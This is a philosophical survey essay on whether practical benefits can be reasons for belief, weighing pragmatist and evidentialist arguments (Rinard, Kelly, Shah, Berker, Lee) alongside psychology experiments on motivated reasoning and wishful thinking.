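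Suppose a driver sees a police car and slows down. Pressing the brake is how she slows down, but her reason for slowing down is that she doesn't want a ticket. Rinard thinks evidence can work like the brake. She describes a person whose family will break up unless she believes in God, and who goes to church and spends time with believers, knowing that she will come across apparent evidence and that belief will follow. On Rinard's view, the evidence causes the person's belief, but her reason for believing is that it will keep her family together.

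This requires that evidence can cause a belief without being the reason for it. Rinard says that a friend's tone of voice can make someone believe that something is wrong, much as the smell of a skunk can remind someone of summer camp. Neither person deliberates or controls what happens, so she asks why the tone should count as a reason when the smell does not.

One answer is that the belief depends on what the tone indicates. If the friend explains that he only has a cold, the listener will normally stop believing that something is wrong. But the memory of camp is no less accurate if the smell turns out to have come from a factory. In another of Rinard's examples, someone counts slowly to ten so that he won't act badly in anger, and learning that he left out seven will not make him angry again.

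Rinard and Leary disagree about forgotten reasons. Rinard imagines a man who needs to believe that a just society is possible in order to go on living. He takes a pill that gives him evidence that such a society is possible and erases his memory of why he took the pill. Rinard says the man's need is still his reason for believing, just as someone may be listening to music in order to calm down even though the music has made her forget why she put it on. On Leary's account, a consideration is not someone's motivating reason if he forgets it before he acts or comes to believe. So if the pill erases the man's memory before it convinces him, he does not believe for a practical reason.

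### Deviant causal chains

Vahid (2022), in *No practical reasons for belief*, argues that cases like these involve deviant causal chains, in which a reason brings about the thing it supports, but in the wrong way. One of Vahid's examples, which he uses to make a different point, illustrates this. A colleague, an expert birdwatcher, says he has seen white ravens on campus. The listener finds this incredible and runs to the garden to check. He slips, falls on his back and sees white ravens in the tree above him. The colleague's report supports the listener's belief and led to it, but the belief rests on what the listener saw.

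Rinard could reply that, unlike the man who slipped, the churchgoer came to believe in the way she had planned, just as the driver slowed down in the way she had planned. But planning doesn't seem to matter. If the man had walked safely to the garden and looked up, his belief would still have rested on seeing the ravens. Likewise, the churchgoer's plan worked by giving her something new for her belief to rest on.

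Schmidt (2021), in *On believing indirectly for practical reasons*, makes a related objection. We can say that someone has a reason to have short hair, but this seems to mean only that he has a reason to get it cut. A practical reason to be in a state of belief may similarly be just a reason to bring that state about, and evidentialists accept that there are such reasons. Hieronymi's distinction between believing something and making oneself believe it supports this objection. Rinard has to say that the reason for bringing the belief about is also a reason for the belief itself. That is natural with wearing socks, but wearing socks doesn't involve taking anything to be true, so there is no evidence to compete with comfort as a reason for wearing them.

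Rinard has another kind of case that escapes this objection. Someone who can't stomach pure cod liver oil may be able to drink it mixed with orange juice, and then choose to drink it for her health. The juice makes drinking it possible but isn't her reason. Similarly, a runner who beat the same rivals last year may be able to believe that she will win again, and choose to believe it because confidence will help her. She responds to her practical reason after she has the evidence, so the evidence doesn't replace it as her reason. However, this works only if she can choose whether to let the evidence convince her, which Roeber claims and his critics deny. Schmidt concludes that pragmatists who think reasons must be able to motivate would probably do better to argue that people have such direct control over belief than to rely on indirect cases.

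Vahid also notes that pragmatists' examples often involve emotions, because something important is at stake. This fits the suspicion that hope rather than a reason moved Mary. It would not help Leary much if Mary would lose her faith on learning that faith makes people miserable, because what would make someone give up a belief need not show what the belief rests on. The man who saw the white ravens would change his mind if his colleague told him they were rare pigeons, but his belief doesn't rest on his colleague's word. This doesn't affect Kelly's argument about the convert, because Kelly infers only that a belief which outlasts a consideration did not rest on it.

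### What each side must say about the parent

Kelly mentions a nervous parent who can't sleep until a phone call confirms that her child has arrived safely. Suppose the hospital parent phones the ward because she needs to be calm for her other children, and a nurse tells her that the operation is going well. Kelly can say that the parent's need for calm was her reason for phoning and the nurse's report is her reason for believing. Rinard must say that this need can also be the parent's reason for believing. This seems wrong, because if the nurse calls back and says she mixed up two patients, the parent will probably lose confidence that the operation is going well, however much she still needs to be calm.

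The case is harder for Kelly if the surgeon puts the son's chances of recovery at 80%. The parent would normally stay undecided at those odds, but she lets them convince her for the children's sake. Leary and Rinard can say that her need for calm is one of her reasons for believing. Kelly must say that it only made the odds look better to her, or that she merely accepts, rather than believes, that her son will recover. His test might help in a case where her sister takes the children home and the parent no longer needs to be calm. If she stays just as convinced, her belief probably didn't rest on that need. If she becomes undecided again, that is some evidence for Leary, though not proof.

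Finally, suppose the surgeon has said the chances are about even, and the parent insists her son will be fine. Leary's argument doesn't cover this case unless something in the parent's evidence sways her. McCormick can say that the parent believes it because she tacitly treats her need for calm as justifying the belief, even if doing so is irrational. Kelly has to say that the parent is only hoping, or that her belief rests on something else, such as the odds of 99 in 100 she read about that morning.

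## How wishes and incentives change what people believe

Even if the parent's belief rests on the odds she read that morning, a wish may explain why she read them and why she has hardly thought about the surgeon's news since. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when what a person wants to believe influences what she concludes. It requires at most indirect control over belief, and often none, since people rarely plan it.

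Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people can't believe whatever they like. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and believes the conclusion only if she finds enough support for it. For example, a student who wants to believe that she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, and work out a theory of why people with her personality tend to succeed. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different conclusion.

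On this view, the parent who hears that the chances are about even needs some reason to be more optimistic, such as the thought that surgeons are cautious or that her son is strong. If she can't find one, she will have to accept the bad news.

### From a wish to a belief

People can protect a belief simply by avoiding evidence against it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, were optimistic before testing but reluctant to take the test. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) cite this study in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* but point out that it can't show whether a wish caused the optimism. Even if it did, evidence still mattered to these people, since they would have had little reason to avoid a test whose result they could ignore.

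People can also look for evidence selectively. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) let participants gather information about their own performance on a task, and found that they tended to search in ways that brought them good news. But Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, found no such tendency in three studies of shoppers who had not yet chosen a product. They regard the bias as well established only for searches after a decision. Perhaps shoppers still want to learn about a product's faults before they buy it.

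Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop looking for evidence. The blog Decision Science News quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of their 1992 experiments. In one, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it damning, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards, hoping to find something good to say about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

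In one experiment, participants put saliva on a paper strip that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some believed the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others believed it would turn green if they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

These participants considered the evidence but wanted more of it before accepting something unwelcome. Thomas Gilovich described this as the difference between asking "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?" *Motivated Reasoning* (2000) reports two experiments that first gave people a preference for or against a brand and then showed them a message about it. Participants processed the message more systematically when it conflicted with their preference. People who scrutinize a message this way can find excuses to reject it,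 but they may also be persuaded if its argument is good. Kunda notes that people seem to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments for them are strong.

A wish can also affect what people see. Mooney's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* reprints the legal scholar Dan Kahan's account of a 1950s study in which students from two colleges watched a film of a football game between their teams. The students were more likely to think the referee was right when he favoured their own side. In a later experiment, Balcetis and Dunning showed people a figure that could be read as a B or a 13, where one reading would get them a drink or food they preferred. People tended to see whichever character suited them. Engelmann and colleagues object that participants in studies like this may think their answers decide what they get. Such studies also use figures with no correct reading, so the researchers can't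 pay people for accuracy.

Wishes can also bias what people remember. But Engelmann and colleagues report that Zimmermann reduced this bias by offering incentives, which suggests that people could still retrieve some of the evidence they seemed to have forgotten.

Pascal's advice to attend mass and live as believers do combines several of these routes. Someone who follows it will hear more testimony from believers and fewer objections, and will have answers ready when doubts arise. Behaving like a believer might also encourage belief more directly. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable when their attitudes conflict with their behavior, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing their attitudes.

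The experimental support for that theory is disputed. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss their failure to replicate one of its major paradigms, though they don't think this refutes the theory. Harmon-Jones and colleagues argued in 2025 that many failed replications in research on motivation and emotion result from messy methods. A response on the blog Replication Index objects that any account of the failures must also explain the successes.

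### Believing in order to persuade

In 2019, two of Engelmann's co-authors, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, tested whether a financial incentive could make people more confident. The biologist Robert Trivers had suggested that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. In the main experiment, 288 participants took an intelligence test and were compared in groups of four. Half learned that they could later earn €15 by persuading interviewers face to face that they had scored in the top two of their group.

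Before the interviews, all the participants privately estimated how likely it was that they had come in the top two. The payment rule made an honest answer the most profitable. Those who expected to do the persuading averaged 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the rest. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.23).

This result is fragile because it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049) and misses it if the analysis leaves out one very pessimistic participant. However, a follow-up experiment with 400 participants found a larger difference, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4% (d = 0.32). Soldà and colleagues also found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others.

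Evidence still had a large influence on what the participants believed. Those with higher test scores were more confident, and those who expected to be interviewed became much more or less confident after feedback that was correct three times out of four. Because chance determined who got misleading feedback, the researchers could also estimate the effect of confidence on the interviewers. Each extra percentage point raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points. Confidence therefore made it easier to win the €15, so the participants had a practical reason to be confident, whether or not they knew it.

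### Wishful thinking under threat

Engelmann and colleagues tested whether fear can make people see what they would like to see. In their first experiment, 60 participants each completed 216 trials. In each trial, a striped pattern appeared for 150 milliseconds, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. If the pattern tilted in one of these directions, there was a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within the next few seconds. The participant's answer had no effect on whether the shock came, so the best strategy was to be accurate.

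Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns but only 68.6% of the threatening ones. The threatening direction changed during the experiment, so a tendency to see left tilts, for example, could not explain the gap. The researchers found a similar effect when they repeated the experiment with 50 people. Their other experiments were online and used money instead of shocks.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | What was at stake | Accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones |
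|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | About 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | About 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | Losing £1 | About 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Judge whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | About 8 points |
| 5, loss version | 300 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.50 | About 14 points |
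| 5, gain version | 300 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Missing a gain of £0.50 | About −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Since guessing would give 50%, the threat removed almost a third of the participants' advantage over guessing. In the first experiment, the researchers also paid participants to report their confidence accurately, and the threat affected reported confidence about as much as it affected accuracy.

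The fifth experiment may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Both versions offered the same possible earnings, but one described them as losses from an initial £16 and the other as gains. Wishful thinking appeared only in the loss version, where participants also reported more anxiety. Most earlier experiments had offered gains. Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, and Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate Mayraz's finding of wishful thinking but found apparent pessimism instead. A meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that wishes affected people's predictions but not their confidence or the probabilities they gave. The effect on predictions may not show a change in belief, because someone can predict that her team will win without really believing it.

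Participants in the gain version may not always have reported what they believed either. A participant could say she hadn't seen a gain pattern so that she might still earn an accuracy bonus if the gain didn't come. But this kind of hedging can't explain the results for losses, because it would have led people to report threatening patterns more often.

### Clearer evidence and payment for accuracy

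Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people trade the comfort of a belief against the cost of being wrong. It predicts that the amount of wishful thinking, *W*, will be

*W* = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ).

Here σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating something bad, *q* is the chance of a shock after a threatening pattern, and *Z* is how bad the shock would be. *M* is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to distort a belief, which is assumed to be harder when the evidence is clearer. People should therefore think less wishfully when the evidence is clearer or accuracy pays more, and more wishfully when they have more to fear.

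Clearer evidence reduced wishful thinking in all of the first four experiments. With electric shocks, the gap in accuracy was about 8 points for the hardest patterns but only about 2.5 points for the easier ones, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant.

Paying for accuracy had much less effect. In the second experiment, raising the bonus from £0.10 to £8 left the gap almost unchanged, at 16.6 and 17.0 points. Participants took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder when more money was at stake, so they had noticed the bonus. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that wishful thinking about threatening patterns cost participants £0.87 in expected earnings, about what they would make in ten minutes on the platform that recruited them. Increasing the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but had no statistically significant effect on the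 gap. Simmons and Massey had earlier found that offering football fans up to $50 for accuracy didn't correct their excessive optimism about their team.

Money helped when people could respond to it by getting better evidence. In the dot task, they had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among the 154 participants who said they sometimes counted, the larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. The 36 who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no statistically significant bias, while those who never counted were right 73% of the time. But participants chose whether to count, and those who always did may have been less prone to wishful thinking anyway.

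Kunda describes similar results from studies in which people expected to justify their judgements to others. This expectation made them less biased, but in Philip Tetlock's experiments it did so only if they had it before they saw the evidence. Trying harder can also make judgements worse. In another study, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they had thought about it more.

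Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't weigh the comfort of a belief against its drawbacks. In their revised model, people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit but not beyond it, and clearer evidence lowers the limit. This is close to Kunda's thesis that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. However, these experiments support the idea of a limit better than Kunda's account of how people reach it, because someone who sees a pattern for 150 milliseconds has little time to search her memory or construct a justification.

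### Prior knowledge instead of wishes

Critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning had another explanation. People might draw flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions seemed plausible given what they already believed.

Some apparent bias is certainly reasonable. Suppose that 1 in 100 operations like the son's leads to a complication, and that the hospital's text messages are wrong 5% of the time. If the parent receives a message reporting a complication, the probability that there really is one is

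(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

After a message that all is well, the probability of a complication is only about 1 in 1,900. She therefore has good reason to phone the ward after bad news but not after good news, and a stranger who didn't care how the operation went would too. The same may be true of the saliva test, since participants who thought they were healthy had some reason to distrust a strip that seemed to show they were ill.

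Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people scrutinise arguments that conflict with their prior beliefs, which may not be what they want to be true. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* describes scientists who accept welcome findings more or less at face value but look for flaws in unwelcome ones. The paper calls the rationality of this practice debatable but notes that it helps bad theories survive. Experiments by Tali Sharot and colleagues have prompted a similar dispute. People in these experiments seemed to give less weight to bad news about their futures than to good news, but critics argue that people who were updating their beliefs correctly could have produced the same results.

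Limits on how people process information could also produce bias without a wish. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, hold that the mind tries to fit beliefs, feelings and goals into a coherent whole. This is usually useful, but it misleads people when some elements are mistaken or have too much weight. On this account, those elements can include wishes as well as errors that nobody wanted to make. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, asks which computations underlie motivated reasoning.

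The best way to separate wishes from prior beliefs is to vary the wish experimentally. Schwardmann and van der Weele chose at random who would hear about the €15, so the two groups should have had the same beliefs about their abilities beforehand. Engelmann and colleagues changed which tilt was threatening for the same person. Prior beliefs can explain much of the older evidence, but they can't easily explain these results.

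### What a wish leaves undecided

These experiments show that incentives and threats can cause beliefs, but the cause of a belief need not be the person's reason for holding it. A participant who expects to persuade an interviewer may remember more of the questions she answered correctly. Those answers could then be her reason for thinking she did well, while the €15 only helped her recall them. She might instead treat the usefulness of confidence as a reason to be confident. She could state a probability of 62% in either case, so that number alone wouldn't show which reason she had.

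Kahan thinks the students watching the football film wanted to feel solidarity with their colleges, but did not consciously treat this as a reason for what they saw. If so, their beliefs don't meet Leary's condition that a person must think of a motivating reason as a reason. They might still meet McCormick's condition, since she allows people to treat something as a reason without realising it.

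The persuasion experiment comes closer than the others to believing for a practical reason, rather than what Kelly calls wishful thinking. A participant threatened with a shock wants the pattern to be safe and would also feel calmer if she believed it was, and either wish may influence her. But in the persuasion experiment, being confident that she came in the top two helps a participant win the €15 whether or not she did.

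Researchers could apply Kelly's test by cancelling the interviews and asking the participants again how well they think they did. If the participants stayed just as confident, their confidence probably didn't depend on the chance to win the money. If they became less confident, that would be some evidence that it had depended on the money, although they might also have remembered questions they got wrong.

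## Why practical grounds for belief are condemned, and the case for them

Confidence made it easier for participants in the persuasion experiment to win €15. Pragmatists think this could have been a good reason for a participant to be confident, whether or not it was anyone's actual reason. Evidentialists say it was only a reason for her to do something that would make her confident, such as dwelling on her best answers.

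The usual example has more at stake than €15. Lee (2024), in *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*, discusses Roderick Firth's example of John Doe, a patient with a disease that is usually fatal. Suppose his chance of recovery is 10%, but would rise to 30% if he believed he would recover. The belief could save his life, but it would still probably be false.

### Arguments from what people are able to believe

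Some evidentialists used to argue that people can have reason to believe only what they are able to believe, and that they can't believe anything without taking themselves to have evidence for it. In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, Reisner (2016) objects that no sense of "able" makes this argument work. If "able" means "able by choosing to", nobody has reason to believe anything, because the argument assumes that nobody can choose what to believe. If it means "psychologically able, given her present state", people have reason to believe only what they already believe or are about to. Someone who is unmoved by photographs of the earth from space would then have no reason to believe it is round.

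Shah instead starts from transparency, and asks why people who deliberate about what to believe seem unable to consider anything except the truth. A general tendency of beliefs to follow the truth wouldn't explain this, because wishful thinking is common and so the tendency must be fairly weak. Shah's explanation is that anyone who has the concept of belief accepts that a belief is correct only if it is true. People apply this standard when they ask themselves what to believe, and so they look for evidence. When they form a belief without deliberating, a wish can still influence them.

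Shah gets from this norm to evidentialism by using his requirement that a reason for a belief must be able to lead a person directly to that belief. He thinks the benefits of a belief can't do this.

Shah's explanation fits the experiments on motivated reasoning well, because the participants didn't deliberate about whether to let a threat or a prize influence them. But the claim that false beliefs are incorrect doesn't settle what people ought to believe. Reisner imagines a farmer whose wheat grows normally in every field but one, where aliens control its growth and leave no trace. The farmer would be correct to believe that aliens are responsible, but it would be odd to say that he ought to believe it. Evidentialists can agree, since he has no evidence of aliens. But once they accept that what a person ought to believe can differ from what is true, they need a further argument that the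 benefits of a belief can never create such a difference.

Rinard rejects Shah's claim about reasons. Clean air is a reason to live in the country, but appreciating it leads a person directly only to an intention to act on it, for example by looking at houses. Shah could reply that clean air is strictly a reason to intend to live there. Rinard answers with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will receive a fortune if she intends today to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she drinks it. She knows she will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, so the prize can't lead her directly to the intention. On Shah's test, the prize is therefore no reason to intend to drink the toxin. Evidentialists may welcome that result and can say that the prize is a reason for her to get herself to intend to drink it, while clean air is still a reason to intend to move.

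Worsnip (2021), in *From Impossibility to Evidentialism?*, finds a simpler problem. People do respond directly and consciously to considerations that aren't good evidence, as when a gambler sees red come up five times and concludes that black is due. At most, people cannot respond this way to considerations they themselves think have no bearing on the truth.

This weaker impossibility doesn't single out evidence. The run of reds can lead the gambler directly to his belief, though it is no evidence for it. Even comfort can pass the test, since someone who thinks a kind God would never let a consoling belief be false can go straight from "this consoles me" to believing it. An evidentialist might restrict the test to people who make no mistakes about what is evidence, but the impossibility doesn't explain why only their responses should determine what counts as a reason.

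What remains might support a coherence requirement that nobody base a belief on something she herself considers irrelevant to its truth. The hospital parent would violate this requirement if she based her belief on her need for calm while knowing that this need had no bearing on her son's recovery. The gambler meets the requirement because he thinks the run of reds is relevant to whether his belief is true.

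### Reasons to believe and reasons to get oneself to believe

Another argument for evidentialism depends on a distinction between kinds of reasons, not on what people can believe. Suppose a demon will exterminate humanity unless people admire him. The threat gives them an excellent reason to try to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason for admiration. Jonathan Way, whom Lee quotes, says that reasons of the wrong kind are no more reasons for an attitude than fool's gold is gold. They are only reasons to want the attitude and to bring it about.

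On this view, John Doe has a strong practical reason to get himself to believe that he will recover, but no reason to believe it. This explains why the doctor in Arpaly's example seems to change the subject by mentioning the health benefits of optimism.

Lee also answers Way's argument that nobody reasons well from the benefits of a belief to its truth, saying that practical reasons need only be premises in good practical reasoning. John can reason that he ought to promote his survival, that the only way to do so is to get himself to believe he will recover, and that he therefore ought to get himself to believe it. But this is a conclusion about what to do, as evidentialists would expect, and Lee agrees with them that, strictly speaking, there are no practical reasons for belief.

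Pragmatists ask why belief should need this distinction when so many other states do not. People call clean air a reason to live in the country as readily as they call it a reason to move there. *Practical Reasons for Pragmatism* summarises Rinard's demand for equal treatment, that the rationality of a belief should depend on its expected consequences, as the rationality of any other state does. The same standard would then apply to wearing socks, living in the country and believing in God.

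Evidentialists can accept the demand but compare belief with admiration. It sounds strange to say that the demon's threat makes it reasonable to admire him, and it might sound strange for the same reason to say that a prize makes it reasonable to believe something. Rinard could insist that the threat is a reason to admire him, but then her argument would have less support from what people ordinarily say.

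Her case also rests on examples that are harder to dismiss than cash prizes. Berislav Marušić argues that a person can't sincerely promise to stay married unless she believes she will. If so, she may have good reason to believe it even when she knows how often similar marriages fail. Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller hold that friendship can give people reasons for belief that aren't evidence. Ryan Preston-Roedder regards faith in people's goodness as a moral virtue, even when it goes beyond the evidence. An evidentialist might answer that someone's determination to stay married is evidence that she will, or that friendship requires her to hear her friend's side before she makes up her mind. These replies may explain many such cases, but probably not the case of a friend who has heard everything and stays loyal.

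Rinard calls her own view Robust Pragmatism. It holds that evidence for a claim is not in itself a reason to believe it. People should usually follow the evidence because doing so is usually in their interests. Suppose a librarian tells an uninterested visitor that a certain book has 412 pages. If believing her would do no good at all, Robust Pragmatism seems to imply, surprisingly, that the visitor has no reason to believe her.

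*Practical Reasons for Pragmatism* complains that philosophers have debated the issue as though evidentialism were true, because they have considered only evidence for and against each view. It argues that there is also a practical reason to be a pragmatist. For each case *i* in which evidence and practical reasons favour different beliefs, let *uᵢ* be how well off a person would be with the more useful belief, and *vᵢ* how well off she would be with the belief the evidence supports. Her practical reason to be a pragmatist is then

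*P* = Σ(*uᵢ* − *vᵢ*),

which is positive because each *uᵢ* is greater than the corresponding *vᵢ*.

This calculation is done one belief at a time, but a general disposition to believe whatever is useful may have drawbacks. Other people may stop trusting the testimony of someone with this disposition, and she may have trouble working out which beliefs are useful if her other beliefs are unreliable. The paper sets aside the possibility that trying to follow pragmatism would leave people worse off. It also concedes that conversion is awkward in both directions. An evidentialist who becomes a pragmatist because of the evidence will afterwards think she converted for the wrong sort of reason, and so will a pragmatist who accepts a bribe to become an evidentialist.

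### Berker's argument from balanced reasons

Many pragmatists, including Reisner, McCormick, Leary and Christopher Howard, hold that there are both practical and evidential reasons for belief. They therefore have to explain how the two kinds of reason combine. Berker (2018) argues in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief* that they have no good explanation.

When someone has equally strong reasons to walk home by the river and through the city, she may take either route. Berker calls this permissive balancing. But when she has equally strong evidence for and against a claim, she must not pick a side. Berker calls this prohibitive balancing. She should suspend judgement, which for him means being committed to neutrality on the question, as opposed to never having considered it.

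Now suppose that Berker offers someone $1,000 to believe that the number of books in his office is odd, and $1,000 to believe that it is even. If these offers are reasons for belief, they seem to permit either belief rather than require her to suspend judgement, which would earn her nothing. So the supposed practical reasons for belief balance the way reasons for action do. Berker thinks this is because they are reasons for action, namely for getting oneself to believe something.

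Pragmatists can't explain the difference this way, which causes trouble when they try to weigh the two kinds of reason together. Suppose they add up the reasons for each option. Evidence of strength 5 for "odd" and 5 for "even" gives the same totals as a prize of strength 5 for holding either belief. Yet the person should suspend judgement in the first case and choose a belief in the second.

Pragmatists might instead let practical reasons decide only when the evidence is balanced, a view people sometimes attribute to Pascal and James. Berker replies that balanced evidence already makes suspending judgement the right response, so there is no tie for practical reasons to break. Also, suppose the evidence is balanced and the person gets $1,000 whether she believes "odd" or suspends judgement. The money alone would permit either, but given the evidence, it seems clear that she should suspend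 judgement.

Reisner proposed in 2008 that when the benefits or costs of a belief are above some very high threshold, only they matter, and that otherwise only the evidence matters. Berker tests this proposal with a case in which something terrible will happen if a person believes that the number of books in a collection is odd. He varies the person's evidence, which might come from friends who have counted the books. The table gives the results for Reisner's proposal and two others.

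| What the friends report | Threshold view | Weighing twice | Extra reason to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One says "even" | "Even" or suspend | "Even" | "Even" |
| One says "even", one says "odd" | "Even" or suspend | Suspend | Suspend |
| One says "even", many say "odd" | "Even" or suspend | "Even" or suspend | "Even" |

The threshold view gives the wrong answer when a single friend reports "even", because the person should believe him. It also gives the wrong answer when two friends disagree. She would have to suspend judgement if there were no threat, and a threat against believing "odd" shouldn't make it all right to believe "even".

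In another version of Reisner's view, the person weighs twice. She first weighs the evidence, and whichever attitude it favours gets a reason of fixed, high weight. She then weighs that reason against the practical ones. This gives the right answer in the first two rows. In the third, the evidence favours "odd", but the threat outweighs the resulting reason to believe it, and no remaining reason decides between believing "even" and suspending judgement. So as more friends report "odd", it becomes permissible again to believe "even", which is absurd.

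The last column adapts a suggestion by Mark Schroeder, who wasn't defending pragmatism. He holds that balanced evidence gives a person an extra reason to suspend judgement. If that reason is strong enough, pragmatists can add up all the considerations without a special rule for evidence. However, once many friends have reported "odd", the evidence is no longer balanced and the extra reason disappears. The one report of "even" is then the only consideration left for either remaining option. Berker also finds it mysterious that the extra reason should always outweigh the evidence on each side, however strong, and he suspects that including it counts the same evidence twice.

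### An answer for the pragmatist

A pragmatist can avoid most of these results by pointing out that evidence for "even" also counts against believing "odd", so when the evidence is balanced, there is as much evidence against each belief as for it. A prize for believing "even" does not count against believing "odd", except that claiming it means giving up any prize for "odd".

James's point that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors suggests a way to calculate this. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false belief costs 2 and suspending judgement is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the number of books is odd, the expected values are:

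- believing "odd": *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2
- believing "even": (1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 1 − 3*p*
- suspending judgement: 0

With balanced evidence, *p* is 0.5 and each belief is worth −0.5, so the person should suspend judgement, which is worth 0. If each belief earns a prize worth 10 but suspending judgement does not, each belief is worth 9.5 and she may choose either. If only believing "odd" and suspending judgement earn the prize, believing "odd" is worth 9.5 and suspending judgement is worth 10, so she should suspend judgement.

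The terrible threat rules out believing "odd" in all of Berker's cases. If *p* is 0.1, believing "even" is worth 0.7, so she should believe it. Believing "even" is worth −0.5 if *p* is 0.5 and −1.7 if *p* is 0.9, so in both of those cases she should suspend judgement. More evidence for "odd" never makes it permissible to believe "even".

This seems a good answer to the charge that any workable way of weighing must be ad hoc. But Berker thinks it should take more money to justify believing "odd" when two careful friends disagree than when there is no evidence at all. The probability could be 0.5 in both cases, and the calculation would then require the same amount. The calculation also requires a common scale for money and truth. And if evidence matters only as a guide to valuable true beliefs, someone could have a truth-related reason to believe one falsehood today in exchange for ten truths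 tomorrow. Many philosophers find that hard to accept.

Berker extends his argument to pragmatists who, like Rinard, deny that purely evidential reasons exist. He suggests that they would say people usually have a practical reason to adopt whichever attitude their total evidence supports. This works like weighing twice, so it again implies that more evidence for "odd" could make it permissible to believe "even". Rinard might avoid this by assigning positive practical value to true beliefs and negative practical value to false ones, as in the calculation above.

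Other pragmatists say that evidential and practical reasons never combine, so there is no answer to what someone ought to believe all things considered. Berker asks them why the two kinds of reason balance differently. They might answer that reasons connected with truth always balance prohibitively. But someone who wants to learn about presidential impeachment may go to either of two libraries that are equally good for reading about it, even though the reasons for going to each are connected with truth. This suggests that the difference depends on whether a reason is for an action or a belief, as Berker's explanation implies.

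Leary's *Epistemic Reasons for Action* (2022) raises a related puzzle for pragmatists who accept both practical and epistemic reasons for belief. If the value of learning about impeachment gives someone an epistemic reason to visit a library, it is unclear why such reasons have so little influence on what she ought to do overall, even though they largely determine what she ought to believe. If there are no epistemic reasons for action, pragmatists have to explain why practical reasons can apply to belief but epistemic reasons can't apply to action.

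### Conflicting requirements

Lee argues that separating reasons to believe from reasons to get oneself to believe fails to remove the conflict in John Doe's case. John practically ought to get himself to believe that he will recover, but he epistemically ought not to believe it. He can meet the epistemic requirement only if he doesn't get himself to believe it, so Lee concludes that John epistemically ought not to do what he practically ought to do. Lee thinks evidentialists have no principled way to decide between the two demands, since practical and epistemic norms concern such different things.

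Lee says that evidentialists can hardly deny that there is an epistemic requirement against John's getting himself to believe, but perhaps they can. A man who pours himself a whisky may know that it will make him reason badly later, but he isn't reasoning badly when he pours it. Likewise, John might act rationally when he takes a pill that will give him an irrational belief. The evidence would count against the belief, but only practical reasons would bear on whether to take the pill.

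Pragmatists can't reply in this way, because they think the practical reason favours the belief itself. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chuang argues that pragmatists need not say which belief is required when evidence favours one belief and practical reasons favour its opposite. The demand for an answer assumes that if someone ought to believe something, she ought not to believe its opposite. Chuang rejects this assumption on the ground that practical reasons can conflict and support incompatible beliefs, even though nobody can hold both.

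Incompatible beliefs can plausibly each have something in their favour, as they would in Berker's case of two $1,000 offers if prizes were reasons for belief. The claim that a person could be required to hold both is harder to accept, because whatever she believed, she would be failing to believe something she ought to. Chuang's reply may protect pragmatism from refutation, but it doesn't help someone in John's position decide what to believe.

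### How stakes can change the evidence a person needs

Practical considerations might affect what people ought to believe without being reasons to believe it. Suppose a mother tells a nurse that, as far as she remembers, her son isn't allergic to penicillin. If the nurse is filling in a survey, that seems enough for her to believe it. If she is about to inject him with penicillin, she should probably check his records first. The evidence is the same in both cases, but a mistake would be far worse in the second.

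According to the view philosophers call pragmatic encroachment, how much evidence a person needs to be justified in a belief can depend on what is at stake. The danger of the injection means that the mother's memory may no longer be enough, though that danger doesn't make an allergy any more likely.

The calculation about the books gives a simple model of this. If a true belief is worth *G* and a false one costs *L*, believing is better than suspending judgement only when

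*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, the probability that the belief is true has to be above two thirds for the expected gain to exceed the expected loss. If a false belief is 99 times as bad, the probability has to be above 99%. A prize for believing would work differently, because the believer would receive it whether or not her belief was true.

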